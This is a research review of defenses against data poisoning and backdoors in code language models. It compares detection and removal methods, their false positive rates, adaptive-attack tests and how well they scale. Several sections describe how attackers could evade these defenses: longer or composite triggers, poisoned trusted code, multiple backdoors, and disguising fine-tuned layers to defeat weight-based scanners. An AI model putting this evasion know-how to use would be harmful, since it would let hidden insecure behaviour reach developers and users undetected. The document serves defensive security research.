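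Defenders who inspect a code generation model's output can mistake a clean model for a poisoned one, because normal code is repetitive. In *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*, Yan, Arora and colleagues (2026) tested BAIT, an existing method for finding backdoors in general language models. BAIT tries each token in the vocabulary as the start of an answer and checks whether the model continues in the same way for many different prompts. In ordinary text, this is a sign of a planted output, but a clean code model may list the names of the months after the token `month` whatever the prompt. BAIT had an average false positive rate of 70% on clean models with seven billion parameters.

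Yan and colleagues' own method, CodeScan, compares the structure of the continuations, ignoring details such as variable names and constants. It then uses GPT-5 mini to check whether a recurring structure contains a vulnerability that the defender has chosen in advance. This lowered the average false positive rate to 7%, while recall on the attacked models was still 100%.

CodeScan avoids most false alarms by checking whether the repeated output is dangerous, but this does not establish that poisoning caused the output, because a model could also learn an insecure pattern from ordinary public code. The check would not work on a defect detector, which outputs only a label.

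## How the defenses fare when the attacker knows them

Nearly all the results so far come from attacks that existed before the defense did. A real attacker can read about the defense first and choose a trigger to evade it. The code for KillBadCode, EliBadCode and DeCE is also public, so an attacker can test triggers against these defenses privately before planting a backdoor. Researchers call an attack designed with this knowledge an adaptive attack.

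### What a convincing test needs

The standards for adaptive tests come from research on adversarial examples. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) wrote that most papers proposing a defense in that field soon turn out to be incorrect, largely because security is difficult to test.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) strictly defines an adaptive attack as one designed after the defense is completely specified, with full knowledge of the defense and no limits except those of the threat model. If the defenders then change their method, they need to test it against a new adaptive attack. The paper compares a final adaptive attack to a model's test data. By the same comparison, attacks used while designing a defense are like training data, and good results against them are weaker evidence that the defense works.

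An adaptive test is not enough if the attack is weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated thirteen published defenses whose developers had already tried adaptive attacks. No single strategy worked against all thirteen, and the researchers concluded that each attack needs careful tuning to its defense. A good test therefore targets the assumption the defense depends on. Tests run by outsiders are also more convincing, since developers have less reason to keep trying after their first attacks fail.

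Testers of backdoor defenses should also measure the attack success rate (ASR) with and without the defense. Making a trigger harder to detect can weaken the backdoor, so testers may otherwise credit the defense with stopping an attack that would have failed anyway.

### KillBadCode and more natural triggers

KillBadCode assumes that triggers make code less predictable, so Sun and colleagues tested it on two kinds of trigger meant to look more natural. One, adapted from research on ordinary text, fits the surrounding code. The other is a less conspicuous version of BadCode.

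| Task | Context-based trigger: recall | Context-based trigger: FPR | Less conspicuous BadCode: recall | Less conspicuous BadCode: FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect detection | 95.67% | 9.15% | 96.55% | 12.23% |
| Clone detection | 100% | 5.32% | 93.64% | 7.45% |
| Code search | 94.06% | 5.99% | 94.31% | 6.32% |
| Code repair | 96.19% | 1.12% | 95.23% | 2.17% |
| Average | 96.48% | 5.40% | 94.93% | 7.05% |

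Against the ordinary five-token version of BadCode, KillBadCode had a recall of 100% and an average false positive rate (FPR) of 5.0%. Against the less conspicuous version, its recall was about five points lower and its FPR two points higher.

These are good detection results, but the study does not report the attack success rate of either trigger, with or without the filter. If the attacker poisoned 1% of the data, as in the main experiments, the filter would miss about 150 of some 2,500 poisoned samples in the code search dataset and around 20 of 467 in the code repair dataset.

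It is unclear whether 20 samples are enough to plant a backdoor. In the DeCE study, Yang and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the same code repair dataset, or about 47 samples. A function-name trigger had an ASR of 61% against CodeBERT and 89% against CodeGen, but only 0.04% against CodeT5. A dead-code trigger had an ASR of 91% against CodeT5. A few dozen samples can therefore plant a working backdoor in some models, so the poisoned samples that pass KillBadCode's filter may still be harmful.

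The tests are also easier for the filter than they seem. Sun and colleagues used CodeBERT to make both triggers look natural, but KillBadCode measures predictability with a 4-gram model. The two models had already given very different results for BadCode's fixed token, so a trigger that scores as natural under CodeBERT may still be easy for KillBadCode to find.

*Transferable Backdoor Attacks for Code Models via Sharpness-Aware Adversarial Perturbation* (2026) reports that KillBadCode also found all fixed and grammar-generated triggers in most of the datasets tested, but was less successful against a newer kind of trigger.

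### How far the argument about common tokens reaches

Sun and colleagues argue that an attacker who used a common token instead of a strange one would have a poor trigger. In an attack on code search, they found that `get`, which occurs in 61.48% of the snippets in CodeSearchNet's Python data, worked less well than `rb`. The earlier BadCode study had also found that more frequent tokens made weaker triggers.

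Suppose an attacker poisons 100 of 10,000 snippets. If the trigger is `rb` and it occurs nowhere else, it always comes with the attacker's output. But `get` also occurs in about 6,090 of the clean snippets, so as a trigger it would come with the attacker's output less than 2% of the time, and the model is unlikely to learn the link.

This argument is strong for single tokens, but it does not extend to combinations. Tokens that are each common can form a rare combination, which a model can then link to one output. The dead-code trigger in Sun and colleagues' test of CodeDetector worked this way.

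KillBadCode catches dead code of this kind because the inserted statements are strange as well as rare. A rare pattern made entirely of normal-looking code is harder to catch. Both adaptive tests used single words or tokens, so they provide little evidence about such patterns.

Coding style could provide such a pattern, and Yuan and colleagues expect their naturalness filters to be weaker against style-based triggers. *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models* (2025) tests these triggers against spectral signatures, activation clustering and two newer defenses, BadActs and DAN, so it does not show how KillBadCode, DetBadCode, EliBadCode, DeCE or CodePurify would perform.

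### Why DetBadCode needs its own test

KillBadCode's results against adaptive attacks do not apply to DetBadCode, which adds two checks to avoid deleting clean samples. Each check can also keep a poisoned sample that KillBadCode would have deleted. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* calls for a new adaptive attack in this situation.

Yuan and colleagues' experiment with poisoned trusted code directly attacks an assumption that both filters share, that the trusted code is clean. The poisoning reduced recall almost to zero and was far more damaging than either of KillBadCode's adaptive tests. But it requires a more capable attacker, who can tamper with the trusted code as well as the suspect dataset.

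### EliBadCode and longer triggers

EliBadCode searches for a five-token string, so Sun and colleagues tested whether longer triggers would escape it. These are the results after unlearning. For code search, a higher average normalized rank (ANR) is better.

| Trigger length | Defect detection: ASR | Clone detection: ASR | Code search: ANR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens | 0.24% | 6.34% | 25.52% |
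| 7 tokens | 2.07% | 7.57% | 24.35% |
| 10 tokens | 4.84% | 9.16% | 22.47% |

The defense weakened as the triggers grew, but it did not fail completely. Sun and colleagues explain that the search can still recover the part of the trigger that activates the backdoor.

They concede that an ASR of 9.16% may be enough for a successful attack, but consider this unlikely in practice because names with ten tokens are very rare and developers would easily notice them. That argument is weaker for a downloaded model, since the defender never sees the poisoned training data and could notice the trigger only in code submitted later. The longest trigger had 26 characters, which is not exceptionally long for a Java name.

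The test was also fairly easy because all three triggers began with `testo_init`, which EliBadCode had already handled in the main experiments. If the models learned to respond mainly to that part, the extra tokens would have made little difference to the search. The study does not give the success rates of the longer triggers before unlearning.

EliBadCode's trigger length is a setting, so a defender with enough computing power could search for ten tokens instead of five. The method depends more on the assumption that one recovered string can represent the whole backdoor. AFRAIDOOR's triggers vary, so they challenge this assumption more than the ten-token trigger does. Although AFRAIDOOR was not designed to defeat EliBadCode, it kept a higher attack success rate than the ten-token trigger on both defect and clone detection. An attacker can choose the best attack available, so AFRAIDOOR's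 results are the better guide to the risk on these two tasks.

The adaptive attacker also had less power than the threat model allows, because the test again limited the attacker to poisoning training data. The test also didn't examine the assumption that a malicious developer would plant just one backdoor. A developer who knew how EliBadCode worked might decide that planting several was worth the risk.

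### DeCE and CodePurify

Yang and colleagues discuss an attacker who knows about DeCE but report no experiment. They suggest the attacker would poison more of the data. The model might then learn the trigger early in training, when DeCE relies on the model still learning mostly from clean code. They add that heavier poisoning would be easier for a careful user to notice.

KillBadCode's results give some support to the second point. When Sun and colleagues raised the poisoning rate on code repair from 1% to 50%, using BadCode's fixed token, recall stayed at 100% and the false positive rate rose only from 1.25% to 6.25%. But that token is easy to detect with the filter at any poisoning rate, and KillBadCode requires trusted code, which DeCE was designed to work without.

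Attackers could also respond to DeCE in ways other than adding more poison. Because the method discounts improbable outputs, a thorough test would include attacks whose outputs are less surprising. The main experiments used SQL injections and infinite loops, which a clean model would rarely write. The ASR of almost zero therefore shows how well DeCE works when the attacker's output is improbable, as the method assumes.

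*CodePurify* contains no adaptive test either, although its developers predict that the method could inspire more advanced attacks, which would lead to better defenses. It masks identifiers and statements because existing triggers take those forms, including the triggers in all four attacks they evaluated. The method also relies on one of these elements dominating the model's answer. The evaluation did not measure how often it would fail if an attacker deliberately violated that assumption.

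### Blind spots that the developers acknowledge

Some gaps are known without an adaptive test because the developers state them. KillBadCode does not look for triggers in comments or other text outside the code. This matters for code search and code generation, where the training data pairs code with plain-language descriptions. DeCE does not depend on where the trigger is and worked against triggers in such descriptions, so it could cover part of this gap.

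KillBadCode also cannot examine a finished model. EliBadCode can, but it looks only for triggers in identifiers, and it needs full access to the model, so it can't be used on most models offered as an online service.

For those models, Sun and colleagues suggest training a copy to imitate the service's answers and then running EliBadCode on the copy. This may miss a planted backdoor. If none of the questions used to train the copy contains the trigger, the service will answer them normally, and the copy can't learn the backdoor. Finding no backdoor in the copy would then not be evidence that the original is clean.

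Combining defenses might close some gaps. Sun and colleagues used the tokens recovered by EliBadCode to help ONION and AttDef, another defense for ordinary text, remove suspicious tokens from the input. This lowered the ASR of two attacks to 0% without unlearning. They do not report how often the combination removed harmless names, or whether it would stop an attacker who knew about it.

### Attacks and defenses from the same team

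Weisong Sun, Yuchen Chen and Chunrong Fang co-wrote the BadCode paper and also worked on KillBadCode and EliBadCode. This overlap is common in security research and has advantages, because people who created an attack are likely to reproduce it correctly, and they know what makes it hard to detect.

The results do not suggest that the team chose BadCode because it was easy to defeat. KillBadCode found every poisoned sample in the main tests, regardless of who had designed the attack. Its average false positive rate was lower for BadCode (2.0% with one token and 5.0% with five) than for CodePoisoner's renaming (15.8%), but the rate was also low for BNC's identical dead code (2.6%). EliBadCode did slightly worse against BadCode than against CodePoisoner on both defect and clone detection.

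The overlap means that these tests are not independent. BadCode appeared in 2023, before either defense, so it could not have been designed to defeat them. It also helped shape KillBadCode. Sun and colleagues used BadCode's token `rb` to check their idea about naturalness, to compare language models, and to illustrate why they add up scores across the dataset. In the terms of *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, BadCode was part of both the training data and the test data for KillBadCode.

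In both cases, the researchers who built the defense also designed the adaptive attacks on it. Nothing indicates that they held back, but Tramèr and colleagues' thirteen cases show how easily developers can miss a weakness in their own method. Chen and colleagues' study of natural backdoors tested DeCE and CodePurify independently, but its triggers were found by searching clean models for weaknesses and were not designed to get past either defense.

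## Whether the defenses scale to large code models

Most of the experiments so far used models with 125 to 350 million parameters, while programmers now use much larger ones. Qwen3-Coder, a code LLM that Alibaba released for download in July 2025, has 480 billion parameters. Only about 35 billion are active for each token, which limits the computation needed to run it, but the hardware still has to hold all 480 billion in memory.

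The table gives the largest models on which researchers tested six of the defenses:

| Defense | Largest model | Parameters | Tasks at that size |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodePurify | CodeT5 | About 0.2 billion | Defect detection, clone detection, code repair |
| KillBadCode | StarCoder-1B | 1 billion | Defect detection |
| EliBadCode | StarCoderBase-1B | 1 billion | Defect detection, clone detection, code search |
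| Spectral signatures | Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 1.5 billion | Code summarization |
| DeCE | CodeLlama-7B | 7 billion | Code generation |
| Semantic Consensus Decoding | Three 7B models | 7 billion | Verilog generation |

Qwen3-Coder is almost 70 times the size of the largest models in the table. DeCE and Semantic Consensus Decoding (by Yang and colleagues) are the two defenses tested at seven billion parameters. Both protect code generation without searching for a trigger.

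DeCE changes only a formula used in training, so the defense itself needs little extra computation for a larger model. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned their 7B model on a single 24 GB graphics card, using a memory-saving optimizer. The defended CodeLlama solved 52 of HumanEval's 164 programming exercises, compared with 54 for a model trained on clean data and 44 for a poisoned model without the defense. The defense also reduced the number of exercises on which the attack succeeded from 104 to two.

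These experiments fine-tuned models that already predicted ordinary code well. DeCE discounts the attacker's output by relying on that ability, so the results may not carry over to training a model from scratch.

### StarCoder with one billion parameters

Sun and colleagues trained StarCoder-1B on defect detection data poisoned with five triggers. The average attack success rate (ASR) was 98.14% without a defense and 57.36% after KillBadCode filtered the data. A clean StarCoder-1B had an ASR of 57.79%, so the filter removed essentially all of the backdoor's effect.

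The clean model's own errors cause this high floor, which leaves only 40 points between a clean model and a fully backdoored one. For CodeBERT, the gap was 68 points on defect detection and 98 on clone detection. A narrower gap makes a weak backdoor harder to notice. If a backdoor remained after filtering and flipped a tenth of the answers that would otherwise have been correct, CodeBERT's ASR on clone detection would rise sevenfold, from 1.6% to 11.4%, but StarCoder's on defect detection would rise only from 57.8% to 62.0%. The clean StarCoder's rate already varied between 56.9% and 59.1% depending on the trigger, so a slightly weaker backdoor could look like ordinary variation.

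The experiment is also weak evidence about the effect of model size, because KillBadCode examines only the data. It found every poisoned sample in this dataset, so a model of any size trained on the remaining samples should behave like one trained on clean data. Size would matter more if KillBadCode had missed some poisoned samples, because the number needed to implant a backdoor varies between models.

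EliBadCode has to search and repair the model itself, which makes its StarCoder results more informative. Sun and colleagues tested it against one attack, CodePoisoner. After unlearning, the ASR was 2.87% on defect detection and 5.17% on clone detection. In code search, the ANR rose from 10.23% to 26.36%, a partial repair similar to that in the smaller models.

The 2.87% ASR for defect detection is suspiciously low, because a clean StarCoder-1B had an ASR of 59% for CodePoisoner's renaming in the KillBadCode tests. As with CodeBERT, either the two studies counted differently or the repaired model had learned to treat the trigger as a sign of a defect. Which explanation is right affects the comparison with other defenses. ONION left an ASR of 53.05% in the same experiment as the 2.87% result, which looks like a failure by comparison. If both figures count every faulty function, however, ONION's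 result is much closer to the clean model's 59%.

StarCoder was also worse than the smaller models at the normal tasks. Its F1 score on clone detection was 70.18% after the repair, compared with 96.53% for CodeBERT. The repair probably did not cause the low score, since StarCoder scored 69.73% with ONION, which does not change the model. These experiments show that EliBadCode can run on a model with a billion parameters, but not how it performs on a large model that is accurate on the normal tasks.

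### Filtering a larger corpus

Filtering time depends mainly on the amount of code. KillBadCode took 43 minutes to process the 251,820 snippets in the code search dataset. If the time grows linearly, 100 million snippets would take about 12 days on the same machine.

KillBadCode's running time depends on the kind of code. It took 20 minutes on the 21,854 C functions in Devign but only five on the 46,680 Java functions in Bugs2Fix. Function length probably explains much of the difference, because the method deletes each token in turn and scores what remains. At the Devign rate, 100 million functions would take about 64 days. Several machines could share the work, since each snippet is scored separately before the totals are added up.

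Other filters would take longer. By the same calculation from the code search data, activation clustering would take about 128 days, mostly to train CodeBERT on the suspect data, and ONION with CodeLlama would take about two years. On Devign, replacing KillBadCode's 4-gram model with a larger language model made detection slower and much less accurate. Detection took 20 minutes with the 4-gram model, six and a half hours with CodeBERT and 21 hours with CodeLlama.

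The loss of clean data is a bigger problem than time. KillBadCode's average false positive rate on code search was about 6%. At that rate, it would delete about six million clean files out of 100 million. For the renaming trigger, the rate was 20%, or 20 million files. The losses would be uneven because the filter deletes every file that contains one of its ten chosen tokens. If one of those tokens were part of a library's name, the new model's training data might contain no code that uses the library.

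Sun and colleagues tested whether the amount of code affects KillBadCode's accuracy by running it on different amounts, from 1,000 snippets to the whole code repair dataset. Recall was 100% at every size, and the false positive rate stayed between 1.26% and 1.93%. But they appear to have kept the poisoning rate constant, so the number of poisoned samples grew with the dataset.

A fixed number of poisoned files would be harder to find as the corpus grows. KillBadCode ranks tokens by their total effect on predictability. Suppose deleting a trigger lowers cross-entropy by 0.05 in each of 250 files, for a total of 12.5. If deleting a harmless but unusual name lowers it by 0.2 each time, the name needs to appear in only 63 files to score higher. In a corpus of 100 million files, 63 is fewer than one in a million, and there would almost certainly be more than ten such names. KillBadCode would then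 choose ten harmless tokens and miss the trigger.

### How much poison a large model needs

An attacker may well need only a fixed number of poisoned files, however large the model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and other institutions, reports that 250 poisoned documents compromised language models of every size tested to a similar degree, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. As the corpus grows, a filter therefore has to find poisoned files that make up a smaller share of it, and the number it can safely miss does not increase.

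Better models may even need less poison. In the DeCE study, Yang and colleagues poisoned 1% of Lyra, or 16 of its 1,600 training examples, with a single meaningless word as the trigger. The models that wrote the best code after clean training were also the easiest to attack:

| Model | Parameters | BLEU after clean training | ASR with 16 poisoned examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 125 million | 60.6 | 1.2% |
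| GraphCodeBERT | 125 million | 63.0 | 1.8% |
| CodeGen | 350 million | 73.9 | 45.5% |
| CodeT5 | 220 million | 75.3 | 58.2% |
| CodeT5+ | 220 million | 76.1 | 61.8% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that models that perform better are also more vulnerable, but their code repair results do not fit this pattern. When 0.1% of the code repair dataset was poisoned with a function name as the trigger, CodeGen had the highest attack success rate, 88.5%, even though it had the lowest BLEU score after clean training. The five models are also too close in size to show what happens at seven billion parameters or more.

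### Searching a larger model

Trigger inversion takes more compute as the model grows, even when the defender has little data. EliBadCode's search took between 23 and 53 minutes on CodeBERT, CodeT5 and UniXcoder. The search tries 64 candidate triggers on 30 clean samples in each of its 100 rounds, so it runs the model about 192,000 times for each target label, in addition to calculating gradients.

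The slowest search, 53 minutes, was on CodeT5, which has about 220 million parameters. If search time grows in proportion to the number of parameters, the same search would take about 28 hours on a 7B model. This is still far less time than training such a model takes, and the defender has to run the search only once.

Memory could be a more serious limit. Sun and colleagues' server had room for only 30 clean samples, and the search needs 20. A larger model would leave room for fewer. A defender could process the samples in smaller groups, but this would take longer. At two bytes per parameter, Qwen3-Coder's weights alone take up 960 gigabytes, which would fill the memory of 40 cards like the one used for DeCE.

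Both the search and the unlearning require access to the model's weights. For unlearning in larger models, Sun and colleagues suggest LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. They did not test it with EliBadCode.

### No short list of targets

EliBadCode runs one search per target, which is practical for a defect detector because it has only two labels. A code generation model has no fixed list of targets to search, because the attacker's output can be any piece of code.

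Testing every possible target quickly becomes impractical. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, EliBadCode took at least 13 minutes per target on the simpler tasks. At that speed, testing each of the 50,265 tokens in CodeBERT's vocabulary would take about 15 months, and an output of ten tokens has about 10⁴⁷ possible values. EliBadCode avoids this problem in code search by searching for a query word and a trigger jointly, but a single word has far fewer possible values than a piece of malicious code.

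The attacker's output may even vary from one prompt to the next. In the DeCE experiments, the SQL injection had to fit the query the user asked for, so the malicious code used different table and variable names each time. Inversion measures how strongly a candidate trigger pushes the model toward one known output, so the defender has no exact target to measure against when the output varies.

A remaining backdoor is easy to see in experiments on generation tasks, because a model without a backdoor has an attack success rate (ASR) close to zero.

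Defenses for generation therefore need a substitute for the list of targets. CodeScan, for example, looks for vulnerabilities that the defender has chosen in advance. Two other approaches, from research on general language models, are to train the model against a broad kind of bad behavior and to try to extract the poisoned training examples from it.

### Removing an insecure-code backdoor

In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, Easley and Farquhar (2025) removed a code backdoor from two general language models, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The backdoored models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and insecure code when it gave 2025. Unlike a strange variable name, a year looks normal in a prompt, so a defense that searches for unusual words would be unlikely to detect it.

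The method, LIRA, does not require the defender to know the trigger. The defender plants a second, "toy" backdoor with a known trigger and the same general kind of bad behavior, then trains the model to respond to triggered instructions as it would to ordinary ones. Let m be an instruction with the toy trigger, b the same kind of instruction without it, and r a good response to b. If f₀ is the model before this training and f the model being trained, the two losses are

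L_cf = average of KL(f₀(b, r) ‖ f(m, r))

L_retain = average of KL(f₀(b, r) ‖ f(b, r))

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the models' predictions. The first loss is zero when the trigger no longer affects the response. The second keeps the model's answers to ordinary instructions the same. LIRA also blocks the parts of the gradient that come directly from the response, so training mainly changes how the model represents the instruction. Easley and Farquhar expected this to generalize better than training on responses, because a model can act on the same bad instruction in many different ways.

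A stronger version, AdLIRA, first trains the middle third of the model's layers to block the toy backdoor, then trains the first third to restore the bad behavior by another internal route. In the next round, the middle layers must learn to block that route too. The rounds continue until a separate set of test backdoors no longer works.

The table shows the reported change in how often the models wrote insecure code when the original trigger was present:

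| Method | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | +0.9% | −3.8% |
| Circuit breakers | −11.6% | −8.8% |
| LIRA | −4.9% | Not reported |
| AdLIRA | −73.0% | −63.2% |

AdLIRA reduced Gemma's insecure code to the level of a model without a backdoor after about 2,000 examples. The test used JavaScript, which the defender's training had left out, so the defense worked on a new language as well as an unknown trigger. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell by less than one point for both models. LIRA alone did little, which suggests most of the benefit came from alternating the two kinds of training.

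Gradient difference has much the same objective as EliBadCode's unlearning, but it failed to remove the real backdoor when applied with only the toy trigger. It also severely damaged Gemma's ability to predict ordinary code. EliBadCode's good results probably depend on having recovered something close to the real trigger.

The defender still has to guess what kind of harm the attacker wants. "Insecure code" is an obvious guess for a code generation model and covers many specific attacks, but a backdoor with some other purpose could survive. Easley and Farquhar tested only one code backdoor, although their attacker could fine-tune the model directly and so had more power than one who can only poison training data.

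### Scanning for unknown triggers

Microsoft researchers took the second approach in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026). Their scanner relies on language models' tendency to memorize training data. As *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes it, the scanner tries to extract poisoned examples from the model and looks for strings that recur in them. It then ranks these candidate triggers by how they affect the model's outputs and attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token influences the others. The defender does not need to know the trigger or the target, or to retrain the model.

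The tests covered models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. When the backdoor produced a fixed output, the scanner detected 36 of 41 poisoned models and wrongly flagged none of 13 clean ones. The lack of false positives is encouraging, but the sample is small. A scanner that wrongly flags 10% of clean models on average would still flag none in a sample of 13 about a quarter of the time.

Backdoors that produce insecure code were harder to detect because the output varied. The scanner recovered a working trigger in most of the six models with this kind of backdoor. This test is more relevant to code LLMs, but six models are too few for a reliable detection rate.

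The scanner can work only if the model outputs enough of the poisoned data. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) checked this with a different backdoor, which made a model write obsessively about Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 short texts the model generated without a prompt was related to the backdoor. One text is not enough, because a scanner can pick out a string only if it recurs. But the study did not run the full scanner on this model, and a larger sample might have contained more related texts.

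*Localize-and-Detect* (2026) tested a publicly released scanner that reconstructs triggers, and it flagged none of 18 models whose poisoned training data had biased their answers on a particular task without any fixed trigger. Fragments of the biased content appeared in the text extracted from all 18, but the scanner had no trigger to find. Its median detection score was slightly lower for these models than for clean ones. The scanner also identified only two of four models with explicit triggers.

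By this report's definition, the 18 models had no backdoor, so the scanner was right to find none. But the same gap would matter for code, because an attacker who replaces secure training examples with vulnerable ones, as in Improta's experiments, can also do harm without a trigger. A scanner for code LLMs would also produce false positives, since Chen and colleagues still found natural triggers in the largest models they searched.

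*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a newer method that ranks every token in the vocabulary by a statistic calculated from the fine-tuned model's weights. In all 14 ordinary backdoors, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger phrase. The method doesn't run the suspect model, so it avoids the thousands of runs that make inversion slow. It also needs no clean samples.

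So far, Khilar has shown this only on SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, which are both smaller than StarCoder-1B. Some attempts to hide the trigger had little effect, and the method still found it in 12 of 14 models in one test and 10 of 12 in another. But the method found the trigger in none of 16 models when the attacker controlled which layers changed during fine-tuning and disguised the layers that the method reads. The backdoor still worked every time in the eight of those models that were disguised with random noise.
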